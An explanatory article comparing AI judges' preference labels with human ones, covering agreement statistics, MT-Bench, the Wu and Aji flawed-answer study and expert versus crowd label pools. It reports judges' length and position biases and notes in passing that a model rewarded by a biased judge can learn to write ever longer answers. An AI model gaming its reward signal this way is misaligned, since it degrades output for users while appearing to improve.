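# AI Judges and Human Preferences: How Well AI Labels Stand In for Human Ones

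## How preference labels are made and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can answer the same request in many ways, and most requests have no answer key. To learn which answers are better, developers collect preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge prefers. The judge may be a person or another language model. A language model in this role is an AI judge, and its verdicts are AI labels. Developers use AI labels because they are faster and cheaper to collect than human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described human evaluation as the gold standard but very slow and expensive, and reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

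Developers use preference labels mainly to train and evaluate models. In training, they use the labels to teach a reward model to score any response, then adjust the main model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when AI judges do. In evaluation, developers show a judge two models' responses to the same prompts, count how often each model wins, and rank models by their win rates.

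### One pair, three kinds of label

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) print an example of the response pairs they gave to AI judges. The prompt comes from a set of conversations that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. A user asks how to steal a car, is told twice that it is illegal, and replies that they don't care. Response A repeats that stealing cars is illegal and dangerous, then suggests Uber or Lyft. Response B says that theft is illegal whether the user cares or not, and adds that everyone would be better off if people followed the law. Neither response helps the user steal a car, and readers could reasonably prefer either one.

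What ends up in the dataset depends on the form the judge has to fill in:

| What the judge thinks | Forced choice | Choice with ties | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better | A | A | A much better |
| A is slightly better | A | A, or perhaps a tie | A slightly better |
| No real difference | A or B, at a guess | Tie | Neither |
| B is slightly better | B | B, or perhaps a tie | B slightly better |
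| B is much better | B | B | B much better |

The forced choice loses the most information. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 members of a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs from the Anthropic set on the five-point scale. The annotators saw no difference in 20% of their judgments, a slight one in 44% and a large one in 36%. Under a forced choice, one label in five would have been close to random, and nobody could have identified those labels from the data.

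How often raters declare a tie also depends on the instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked their human raters to use the tie button sparingly. The raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) were explicitly allowed to tie and had a fourth option for pairs in which both responses were bad or impossible to judge. A tie is evidence that the gap between two responses is small, but human preference datasets seldom allow indifference, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), because it seems to carry no useful information about the responses.

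*ResponseRank* (2025) describes several ways to measure the size of the gap between two responses, including having raters use a slider from −1 to 1, asking them which of two comparisons is easier to decide, and having them sort items into tiers and then state how far apart the tiers are. All of these require more work from raters than clicking A or B.

Judges can also rate each response separately instead of comparing responses. Designers usually prefer comparisons because they think people find them easier, but the evidence is mixed. When Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people rate the same responses one at a time, the raters agreed with each other about as well as they had on the comparisons. But a person's separate ratings implied the same label as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts who judged the beauty of images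 gave less noisy comparisons than ratings. The results may differ because one study used chat responses and the other used images. Either way, the format affects the label, so comparing human ratings with an AI judge's pairwise choices adds a source of disagreement unrelated to the judge.

### Who gives the labels

Crowdworkers are paid annotators whom researchers recruit without requiring subject knowledge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use stored facts about them, recruited participants through the Prolific website and paid them 14 US dollars an hour. Experts are supposed to have training in the subject of the prompt, but the standard varies between studies. Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 raters as experts because most were graduate students, and paid them about 35 dollars an hour. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the public website where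 the same researchers let anyone compare two anonymous chatbots, fit neither group because they are unpaid and choose their own questions.

An AI judge typically receives a written instruction, the prompt and the two responses, and returns the letter of the response it prefers, often with a short explanation. It can also score each response separately, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one.

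Some datasets mix these sources. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models in law, annotators with a legal background wrote marking criteria, and a commercial model scored responses against them wherever a simple rule could not. The researchers built pairs from the scores, had a person check each pair, and kept only those where the person agreed with the automatic preference. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but the finished set can't be used to estimate how often people agree with the scoring model, because it leaves out the disagreements.

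### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two judges give the same label. It is easy to misread because two judges who guess will agree fairly often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each choose A half the time and give the same label on 70% of pairs. If they had labelled at random, they would both have chosen A on a quarter of the pairs and both chosen B on another quarter, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

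If both judges instead choose A 80% of the time, with raw agreement still at 70%, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa falls to about 0.06 because the judges agree only two percentage points more often than expected by chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect among three AI evaluators that labelled the same material on treatment. In one category, the evaluators had high raw agreement but low kappa because nearly all the labels were the same. Their kappa averaged only 0.118 across categories.

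Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when labels are evenly split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies that compare AI judges with human experts, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, and links the gap to one category dominating. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which is roughly what an even split would produce with only two labels.

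Allowing ties adds a third label. If all three labels are equally common, chance agreement falls from 50% to 33%, so a lower raw figure can represent the same skill. Researchers must also decide what to do when one judge picks a side and the other declares a tie. For the same labels from the same human annotators, Dsouza and Kovatchev report 59% agreement if only identical labels count and 81% if a tie counts as agreeing with any label. Their kappa, weighted so that choosing opposite sides counts as a larger disagreement than a tie against a side, is 0.40. The 80% figure for GPT-4 leaves ties out.

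Some studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa. Alpha is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can be used with any number of judges and when some labels are missing.

### People as the yardstick

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the training methods, notes that preference data are judgments made under particular instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. When they do, no AI judge can match both, so 70% agreement with people can be a better result than it sounds. The natural baseline is how often people agree with one another on the same items. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) explicitly uses this baseline to avoid holding AI labellers to a higher standard than human ones.

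In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether model responses broke particular rules, giving yes-or-no labels rather than preferences. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With only 90 human-human comparisons, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) also compares judge-human agreement with human-human agreement, but for grading factual answers. It computes an AI judge's kappa with each of three people, averages the three values, and compares the average with a human-human kappa of 0.801.

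People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants rejudged 75 of their pairs after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but one would expect people to be more consistent when their first preference was stronger.

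A judge can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves across two sessions, so 68% is not an upper limit for judges. If each person gives their usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, their two sessions will match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. A judge that always gave the person's usual answer would match them on 80%.

The same effect separates agreement with one person from agreement with a majority. Suppose a pair has a right answer, or at least an answer that most people would settle on, and that five independent raters each find it 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

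10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

So the majority is right about 84% of the time. Here is how AI judges of different accuracy would look beside these raters, if the judges' errors were independent of theirs:

| How often the AI judge is right | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 63% |
| 85% | 64% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% | 84% |

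Two of the human raters agree with each other 58% of the time, and a perfect judge agrees with any one of them only 70% of the time. A study that reported only the 70% would make the perfect judge look mediocre. The table also shows how a researcher can raise a judge's score without changing the judge, by collecting more human labels per pair and scoring the judge against the majority vote. A judge's agreement with a majority should never be compared with people's agreement with each other as if the two were the same measure. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. In their data, again without ties, experts agreed with each other on 81% of first-turn votes and with the human majority on 90%, presumably in part because each expert's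 own vote counts toward the majority.

The gain from voting depends on raters making independent errors. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three AI judges on the safety of responses to users who show signs of psychosis. The vote reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the judges individually reached 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The two weaker judges partly explain why the vote did not beat the best one. Shared mistakes would explain the rest, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the judges make. AI judges may be especially prone to shared mistakes, since the small models that Dsouza and Kovatchev tested agreed with one another far more closely than they agreed with people.

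### From labels to scores

Training needs a number for each response, and the labels supply only comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives response A a score sA and response B a score sB and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%. If 55% of judges prefer A, the gap is about 0.2, and if 95% prefer A, it is about 2.9. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores so that the formula gives high probability to the judges' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response 2.9 higher than the rejected one, and about 3 if the scores are reversed.

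Preference strength can mean how much better one judge thinks a response is, or what share of judges choose it. The formula links the two. The repeat judgments above fit that link, since people were more consistent when they felt more strongly, but it is still an assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that researchers use the model because it yields a simple training objective, and that using it does not imply that human values really are a single number.

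An AI judge can distort the gap a reward model learns between two responses, even if the judge always chooses the more popular one. If people split 55 to 45 in favour of one kind of response on 100 similar pairs, a judge that always picks that kind matches the human majority on all 100 pairs and individual people on about 55. A reward model trained on the human labels would learn a gap of about 0.2. One trained on the AI labels, which are unanimous, would widen the gap as far as its training allowed.

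### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Random errors fall in both directions, so over many labels they shrink the measured gap between two responses but leave the better one ahead. Suppose a judge records the wrong label on one pair in five, regardless of what the responses contain. A response that should win 95% of the time wins 77%, and its apparent lead in score drops from 2.9 to 1.2. A response that should win 55% of the time wins 53%. Developers therefore need more labels to detect small gaps.

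Collecting more labels makes an estimate more precise but does not remove systematic errors, because they all lean in the same direction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared an answer that drew on stored personal facts with one that did not. Among the pairs on which they had a clear preference, they chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. An AI judge chose it 67% of the time, and a ready-made reward model that received the same personal facts chose it 81% of the time. More labels from either the judge or the reward model would still favour personalisation more than these participants did.

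Length bias is one of two systematic errors that come up constantly in research on AI judges. It is a tendency to prefer the longer response beyond what its quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues took an answer about molecular biology that contained a two-item list and inserted reworded copies of both items above the originals. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, Anthropic's model, both preferred the padded answer and praised its extra detail. Outside such experiments, it is hard to tell whether a preference for the longer answer is bias, because longer answers sometimes do contain more of what a person wants. The participants in the memory study also tended to choose the longer answer and the one with more headings.

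Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of the order in which it is shown. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan in both orders, it favoured whichever came first, and both times it explained that its choice was more detailed. Researchers can correct for this fairly easily by running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. They can also shuffle the order, so that the bias becomes random error and doesn't consistently favour one response. Shuffling doesn't correct a bias toward longer responses, because order doesn't change a response's length.

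### Three meanings of "good proxy"

The claim that AI labels are a good proxy for human labels can mean that an AI judge gives the same label as people on each pair, that it ranks models in the same order as people do, or that training on its labels produces a model as good as one trained on human labels. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

An AI judge can rank models correctly even if it mislabels many pairs. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 70% of prompts, and the judge mislabels 30% of pairs at random. X still wins 58% of the judge's comparisons, and with enough prompts that lead is clear. The close match that Zheng and colleagues found between win rates from AI judges and from people is therefore useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show how far to trust a single label.

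A judge can also agree with people on most pairs and still get the ranking wrong. Suppose people prefer X to Y in 52% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of pairs, but all of its mistakes favour Y because Y's answers are longer. The judge then prefers X in only 47% of pairs and ranks Y above it.

Training is the hardest to predict from the other two because it changes the responses. A judge's bias toward longer responses may alter few labels in a dataset where paired responses have similar lengths. But a model rewarded according to that judge's preferences can learn to write longer and longer answers, until its responses are unlike any on which researchers measured agreement. A judge that ranks ten existing models correctly may still misrank an eleventh that was trained on its preferences. However, developers may be able to train a good model with a judge whose mistakes are frequent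 but random, if they collect enough labels.

The only direct test of whether AI labels can stand in for human ones is to train one model on each and have people compare the results. If an AI judge compares them instead, its biases can look like improvements. Most studies of agreement stop well before this point. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* built a reward model that predicted participants' clear preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an AI judge asked directly. It left to future work whether an assistant trained with that reward model would serve users better.

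## MT-Bench and the flawed-answer experiment of 2023

Two studies from 2023 compared GPT-4's preference labels with people's and reached very different results. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, and that experts and crowdworkers agreed with each other no better. The difference comes partly from how the researchers counted ties, and probably also from the answers they asked people to judge.

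### The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena votes

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's 80 questions for their study, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions.

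The 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes in total, with each judging answers to at least 20 questions. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed. They also drew 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by visitors from 2,114 IP addresses, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judge the same conversations.

Two features of the MT-Bench set-up may have raised agreement between annotators and GPT-4. Annotators could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, which probably removed some of the hardest comparisons. Whenever an annotator disagreed with GPT-4, the website also showed GPT-4's verdict and reasons and asked whether they were reasonable. Annotators called them reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their own vote 34% of the time. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4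 can help people judge better. Annotators could also have learned GPT-4's standards from its reasons as they went along.

| Judges | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an annotator, first turn | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two annotators, first turn | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and an annotator, second turn | 66% | 85% | 65% |
| Two annotators, second turn | 67% | 82% | 67% |
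| GPT-4 and an Arena visitor | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena visitor | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude-v1 and an Arena visitor | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Dropping ties raises agreement partly because judges match by chance more often with two labels than with three, and partly because it removes the pairs that at least one judge found too close to call. In 100 typical first-turn comparisons, GPT-4 and an annotator both picked a winner in about 64, choosing the same one in about 54 and opposite ones in about 10. Both declared a tie in about 12, and only one did in the remaining 24. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether either answer was better.

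Two annotators picked opposite winners about 13 times in 100, so GPT-4's lead of 85% to 81% amounts to about three fewer contradictions per 100 comparisons. A lead that small could be due to chance, since the figure for pairs of annotators comes from only 479 comparisons. The lead also disappears on the second turn when ties are included.

Agreement without ties can be misleading because it leaves out comparisons where the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. In the Arena figures, this excluded about half of the comparisons by GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and their agreement on the rest was almost as high as GPT-4's. Their scores of 83% or 84% therefore greatly overstate how useful they would be to a developer who needs a label for every pair.

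The AI judges also agreed with each other more often than with people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 matched Claude-v1 on 95% of the Arena comparisons and GPT-3.5 on 94%, but matched visitors on 87%. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about what people prefer.

### Close pairs, answer order and padding

Agreement depended heavily on which two models had written the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with annotators on about 70% of comparisons between models with similar win rates, and on nearly all comparisons where one model was much better than the other. The 85% average therefore depends partly on which six models the researchers included. A set without LLaMA-13B would have had fewer easy comparisons and probably a lower average. Developers who collect labels for training often compare two responses from the same model, so they should probably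 expect agreement closer to 70%.

To test position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to the AI judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 30%, and favoured whichever came second for 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer for 75% of pairs, partly because it favoured the name "Assistant A". When the researchers swapped the names, its consistency rose to 56% and it favoured the second answer more often than the first.

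This was a hard test because even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. It was also much more consistent on maths and coding questions (86% each) than on the humanities (36%). Position seems to matter most when the answers are close and the judge has little else to go on.

Consistent judgments can still be inaccurate. In a separate test with ten maths questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times out of 20. This fell to 3 times when GPT-4 first solved the problem itself and used its solution as a reference. Adding three sample judgments to GPT-4's instructions raised its consistency on the similar pairs from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with annotators stayed about the same.

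The length test applied the padding from the molecular biology example to 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could recognise repetition, but the test did not measure how it would judge a longer answer that contained more information, some of it wrong.

More recent judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points off an even split. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. But they used only one set of instructions,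 and they caution against concluding that length bias has gone away in general.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

Wu and Aji wanted to know how judges weigh one kind of flaw against another. They took 40 questions from an earlier set of 80 that members of Zheng's group had published. They left out maths, coding and estimation questions because these need expertise, and writing and roleplay questions because these are too subjective. A typical remaining question is about the most effective ways to deal with stress.

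GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each question, following instructions about which flaws to include. It wrote six kinds of answer, each at about 100 words and again at about 50: no errors, one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major factual errors, the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English, and the grammatical mistakes of an intermediate learner. Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

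For the stress question, the answer with minor errors recommends ten hours of sleep and names a made-up meditation guide. The answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. The learner's answer gives sensible advice in broken English.

Twelve answers per question make 66 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders across 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged all of them, as did 377 crowdworkers in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each crowdworker had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 99%, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a judgment.

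Twenty experts judged only 200 comparisons, ten each. They qualified as experts by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in reading English rather than in stress or any other subject. They received the same instructions as the crowdworkers.

### What each group punished

Wu and Aji treated each kind of answer as a player in a tournament and rated it with Elo, the system that chess organisations use. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. An answer rated 400 points above another should win ten times for every loss. All ratings started at 1000, and a tie counted as half a win for each side. Each cell in this table lists the 100-word answer first and the 50-word answer second.

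| Flaw | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
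| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Every group ranked the long, correct answer first, but they disagreed about the others. Among the long answers, experts marked down major factual errors most and bad grammar very little. GPT-4 and Claude-1 penalized grammar more than factual errors, ranking the accurate answer in broken English below the one with several major errors. Crowdworkers rated those two answers about the same and cared more about length than about either flaw. They rated the long answer with several major errors (1025) above the short, correct one (970).

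In the abstract of the January 2025 conference version, Wu and Aji report as a general finding that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. That fits the crowdworkers reasonably well but not the experts, who rated the long answer with major errors (892) well below both the short correct answer (1029) and the long ungrammatical one (1108).

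GPT-4 may have detected more factual errors than its overall verdicts suggest. Wu and Aji ran a second round in which judges rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. When GPT-4 chose an overall winner, it rated the long answer with several minor errors above the short correct answer, 1206 to 1096. When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answer higher, 1158 to 993. So it could often identify the more accurate answer, but gave accuracy less weight than detail when picking an overall winner. Crowdworkers judging accuracy alone still gave nearly the same rating to a short correct answer (963) and a short answer with several major errors (955).

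The experts were so lenient about grammar apparently because they either missed many of the mistakes or didn't think they mattered much. In the second round, when they judged language alone, they rated the long ungrammatical answer at 992, close to the 1010 they gave the long answer with major factual errors, which had no planted language mistakes. GPT-4 rated the same two answers at 560 and 995.

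### Length, ties and the spread of ratings

All four groups chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, with the strongest tendency in GPT-4 and the weakest in the experts. Some of this preference may have been reasonable, because the AI judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion and a 100-word answer has room for more detail. The short flawed answers were also worse because they had about as many mistakes as the long ones in half the length.

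Comparing only the two correct answers avoids that second problem. The ratings imply that the long version would beat the short one 67% of the time with crowdworkers, 68% with experts, 82% with Claude-1 and 90% with GPT-4. Experts and crowdworkers favor the longer answer about equally here, and the AI judges still favor it much more.

This is consistent with GPT-4's good performance on the padded lists. That padding repeated what the answer already contained, whereas Wu and Aji's longer answers contained more detail. GPT-4 seems to have been good at discounting repetition but inclined to reward added detail, even when some of it was false.

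The ratings from people were also much closer together than those from the models. Crowdworkers' ratings ranged from 921 to 1091 in Wu and Aji's table (their text gives 926 to 1086), experts' from 832 to 1162, Claude-1's from 662 to 1320, and GPT-4's from 582 to 1482. At these ratings, the best kind of answer would beat the worst about 73% of the time with crowdworkers as judges and over 99% of the time with GPT-4.

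Wu and Aji call the human judges indecisive, and people did declare more ties than the AI judges. But ratings also bunch together when judges guess, or when individual judges have consistent but different preferences. The small number of expert comparisons probably also made the experts' range of ratings too narrow. Elo ratings all start at 1000 and need many comparisons to move apart, and each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, against 880 for the other groups.

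The order of the answers affected human judges as well as models. GPT-4 and Claude-1 tended to favour the first answer, while experts tended to favour the second. Wu and Aji describe the crowdworkers as almost unbiased in one part of the paper and as clearly favouring the first answer in another.

### Agreement close to chance

Wu and Aji measured how often the groups agreed on individual comparisons, using Cohen's kappa with all ties included:

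| | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Experts | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | | | 0.51 |

Only the two AI judges agreed with each other to any real extent. The expert figures come from 200 comparisons, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, so they can't show that experts agreed more with Claude-1 than with GPT-4 or the crowd. The low agreement between crowdworkers and the AI judges is much more certain because it is based on all 5,280 comparisons.

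Experts, crowdworkers and AI judges seem to have shared some preferences. The rank correlation between experts' and GPT-4's ratings of the twelve kinds of answer is 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between crowdworkers and GPT-4 it is 0.89. Most of the difference between experts and GPT-4 comes from the long ungrammatical answer, which experts ranked fourth and GPT-4 tenth.

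Noisy labels probably explain, at least for the crowdworkers, why the groups agreed more on rankings than on individual comparisons. But Wu and Aji had only about one crowd label and one expert label per comparison, so they could not measure how often two experts, or two crowdworkers, agreed. GPT-4's kappa of 0.09 would be about as good as another expert's if two experts would also have reached only 0.1, but GPT-4 would be a poor substitute if they would have reached 0.5. The experiment can't show which is true, which matters when comparing it with the 2026 studies of annotator pools.

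### Why the results differ

Wu and Aji explain the conflict with Zheng and colleagues by noting that the figure of more than 80% excludes ties and inconsistent verdicts, and that agreement falls to about 60% when they are included. They call this slightly better than random guessing and consistent with their own results. But random guessing among three equally common labels would give 33% agreement, so 60% is well above chance. If the labels were equally common, GPT-4's 66% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.49.

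Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, checked this with the original votes. They took the 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes, kept the ties, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.396 between GPT-4 and people and 0.478 between people. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with people somewhat less than people agreed with each other. Ties and chance agreement therefore explain much of the difference between 85% and Wu and Aji's kappa of around 0.1, but a gap of about 0.3 remains between that kappa and the alpha for GPT-4 and people.

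The alpha figures are a fairer comparison than Haldar and Hockenmaier's raw agreement rates, which make GPT-4 look much worse (67%, versus 83% for people). The researchers scored both against the majority human vote, which includes each person's own vote and so inflates the human rate.

Norman and colleagues report that their 21 judges reached 79% to 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, but most of it seems to come from human ties, which their raw figures leave out and their kappa appears to include. With three equally common labels, correcting 85% for chance gives a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

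The same figures suggest that MT-Bench can now barely distinguish good judges from very good ones. The best judges of 2026 match people no more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. Yet on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer, the same 21 judges have kappas ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. Disagreement among the human annotators probably limits how high any judge can score on MT-Bench.

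Harder pairs may explain some of the remaining gap between the two 2023 studies. The MT-Bench data allow a partial test, since they show agreement falling to about 70% for closely matched models. If there were no ties and each side were chosen equally often, that would be a kappa of about 0.4, and including ties would lower it further. However, Wu and Aji's pairs were hard in a somewhat different way. Many were hard only for people who read quickly or weighed several qualities at once. Anyone who checked the facts could tell a correct answer from one that recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

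That second difficulty comes from the way Wu and Aji constructed their answers. When real models differ a lot in quality, the weaker one is often less accurate, less clear and worse at following instructions, so judges with different priorities still choose the same winner. Wu and Aji separated these qualities, so a judge had to decide whether an accurate answer in broken English was better than a fluent one full of mistakes. Experts and AI judges made opposite choices on those answers.

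This is the most convincing explanation for the rest of the gap, but neither paper tests it directly. Wu and Aji could have compared agreement on pairs where one answer was simply better with agreement on pairs that required a trade-off. They had 80 comparisons from the crowdworkers and AI judges for every pair of answer types, enough for a rough estimate, but they did not report this breakdown. The experts supplied only about three comparisons per pair of types, too few to be useful.

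The annotators may also have differed in care or in how they understood the task. Haste seems unlikely to be the cause, since Wu and Aji's experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the pay rates that Zheng and colleagues give imply less than a minute per vote, often on longer answers. Instructions about ties are a more likely cause, because Zheng and colleagues discouraged ties and Wu and Aji's annotators used them freely. To separate the effect of the annotators from that of the answers, the same people would need to judge both natural and flawed pairs under the same instructions, with several labels for each pair.

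## Expert and crowd labels compared, and which of them AI judges match

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied how an evaluation changes when its human labels come from a different pool of annotators, using a public dataset in which experts and crowdworkers had labelled the same pairs. The two pools often disagreed on single comparisons but ranked six models identically. Three AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers slightly more often than with the experts.

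### Who the experts and crowdworkers were

The dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale. MultiPref's creators assumed that annotators within a group did not vary and left others to test this assumption. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studies the same labels, reports that all 189 annotators were fluent English speakers recruited through Prolific. The dataset's creators decided who counted as an expert by education, such as whether someone had a bachelor's or graduate degree. Jha calls the experts "screened domain experts", but education is a looser standard than the professional qualifications used in studies of health and science. The expert and crowd pools may therefore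 differ less than their names suggest.

A degree also doesn't settle many of the questions that divided them. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of the pairs on which MultiPref's annotators disagreed and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a likely cause in 38% of these pairs, formatting in 20%, and factual or other errors in only 14%. In one pair, the responses to a user asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.

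Jha also compared two pools on MT-Bench, where both the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had voted on 292 items. This comparison helps show how much two pools can differ when both are supposed to be expert, but it can't show how experts differ from a crowd.

### How often the pools disagree

Jha's main analysis kept only the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, because a pool of two has a majority only when both agree. Expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265. In the other disagreements, one pool chose a winner and the other declared a tie. On the 246 MT-Bench items that passed the same filter, the labels differed on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

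Keeping the other comparisons requires a rule for pools that split, and the rule makes a big difference:

| How a split pool gets its label | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out comparisons with a split pool | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
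| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha calls 9.2% a floor because comparisons on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier than average. But the 2.5% in the second row comes from the same 265 or so comparisons, divided by all 10,461. The rule inflates the 29.8%, because when the experts split between A and B, it records their choice as A, which counts as a reversal whenever both crowdworkers chose B.

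Even the 9.2% doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four annotators come from one population, and each independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Both members of a pair pick it 64% of the time, and both pick the other response 4% of the time. Among comparisons on which both pairs are unanimous, the two pairs would name opposite winners on

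(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.64² + 0.04² + 2 × 0.64 × 0.04) ≈ 11%

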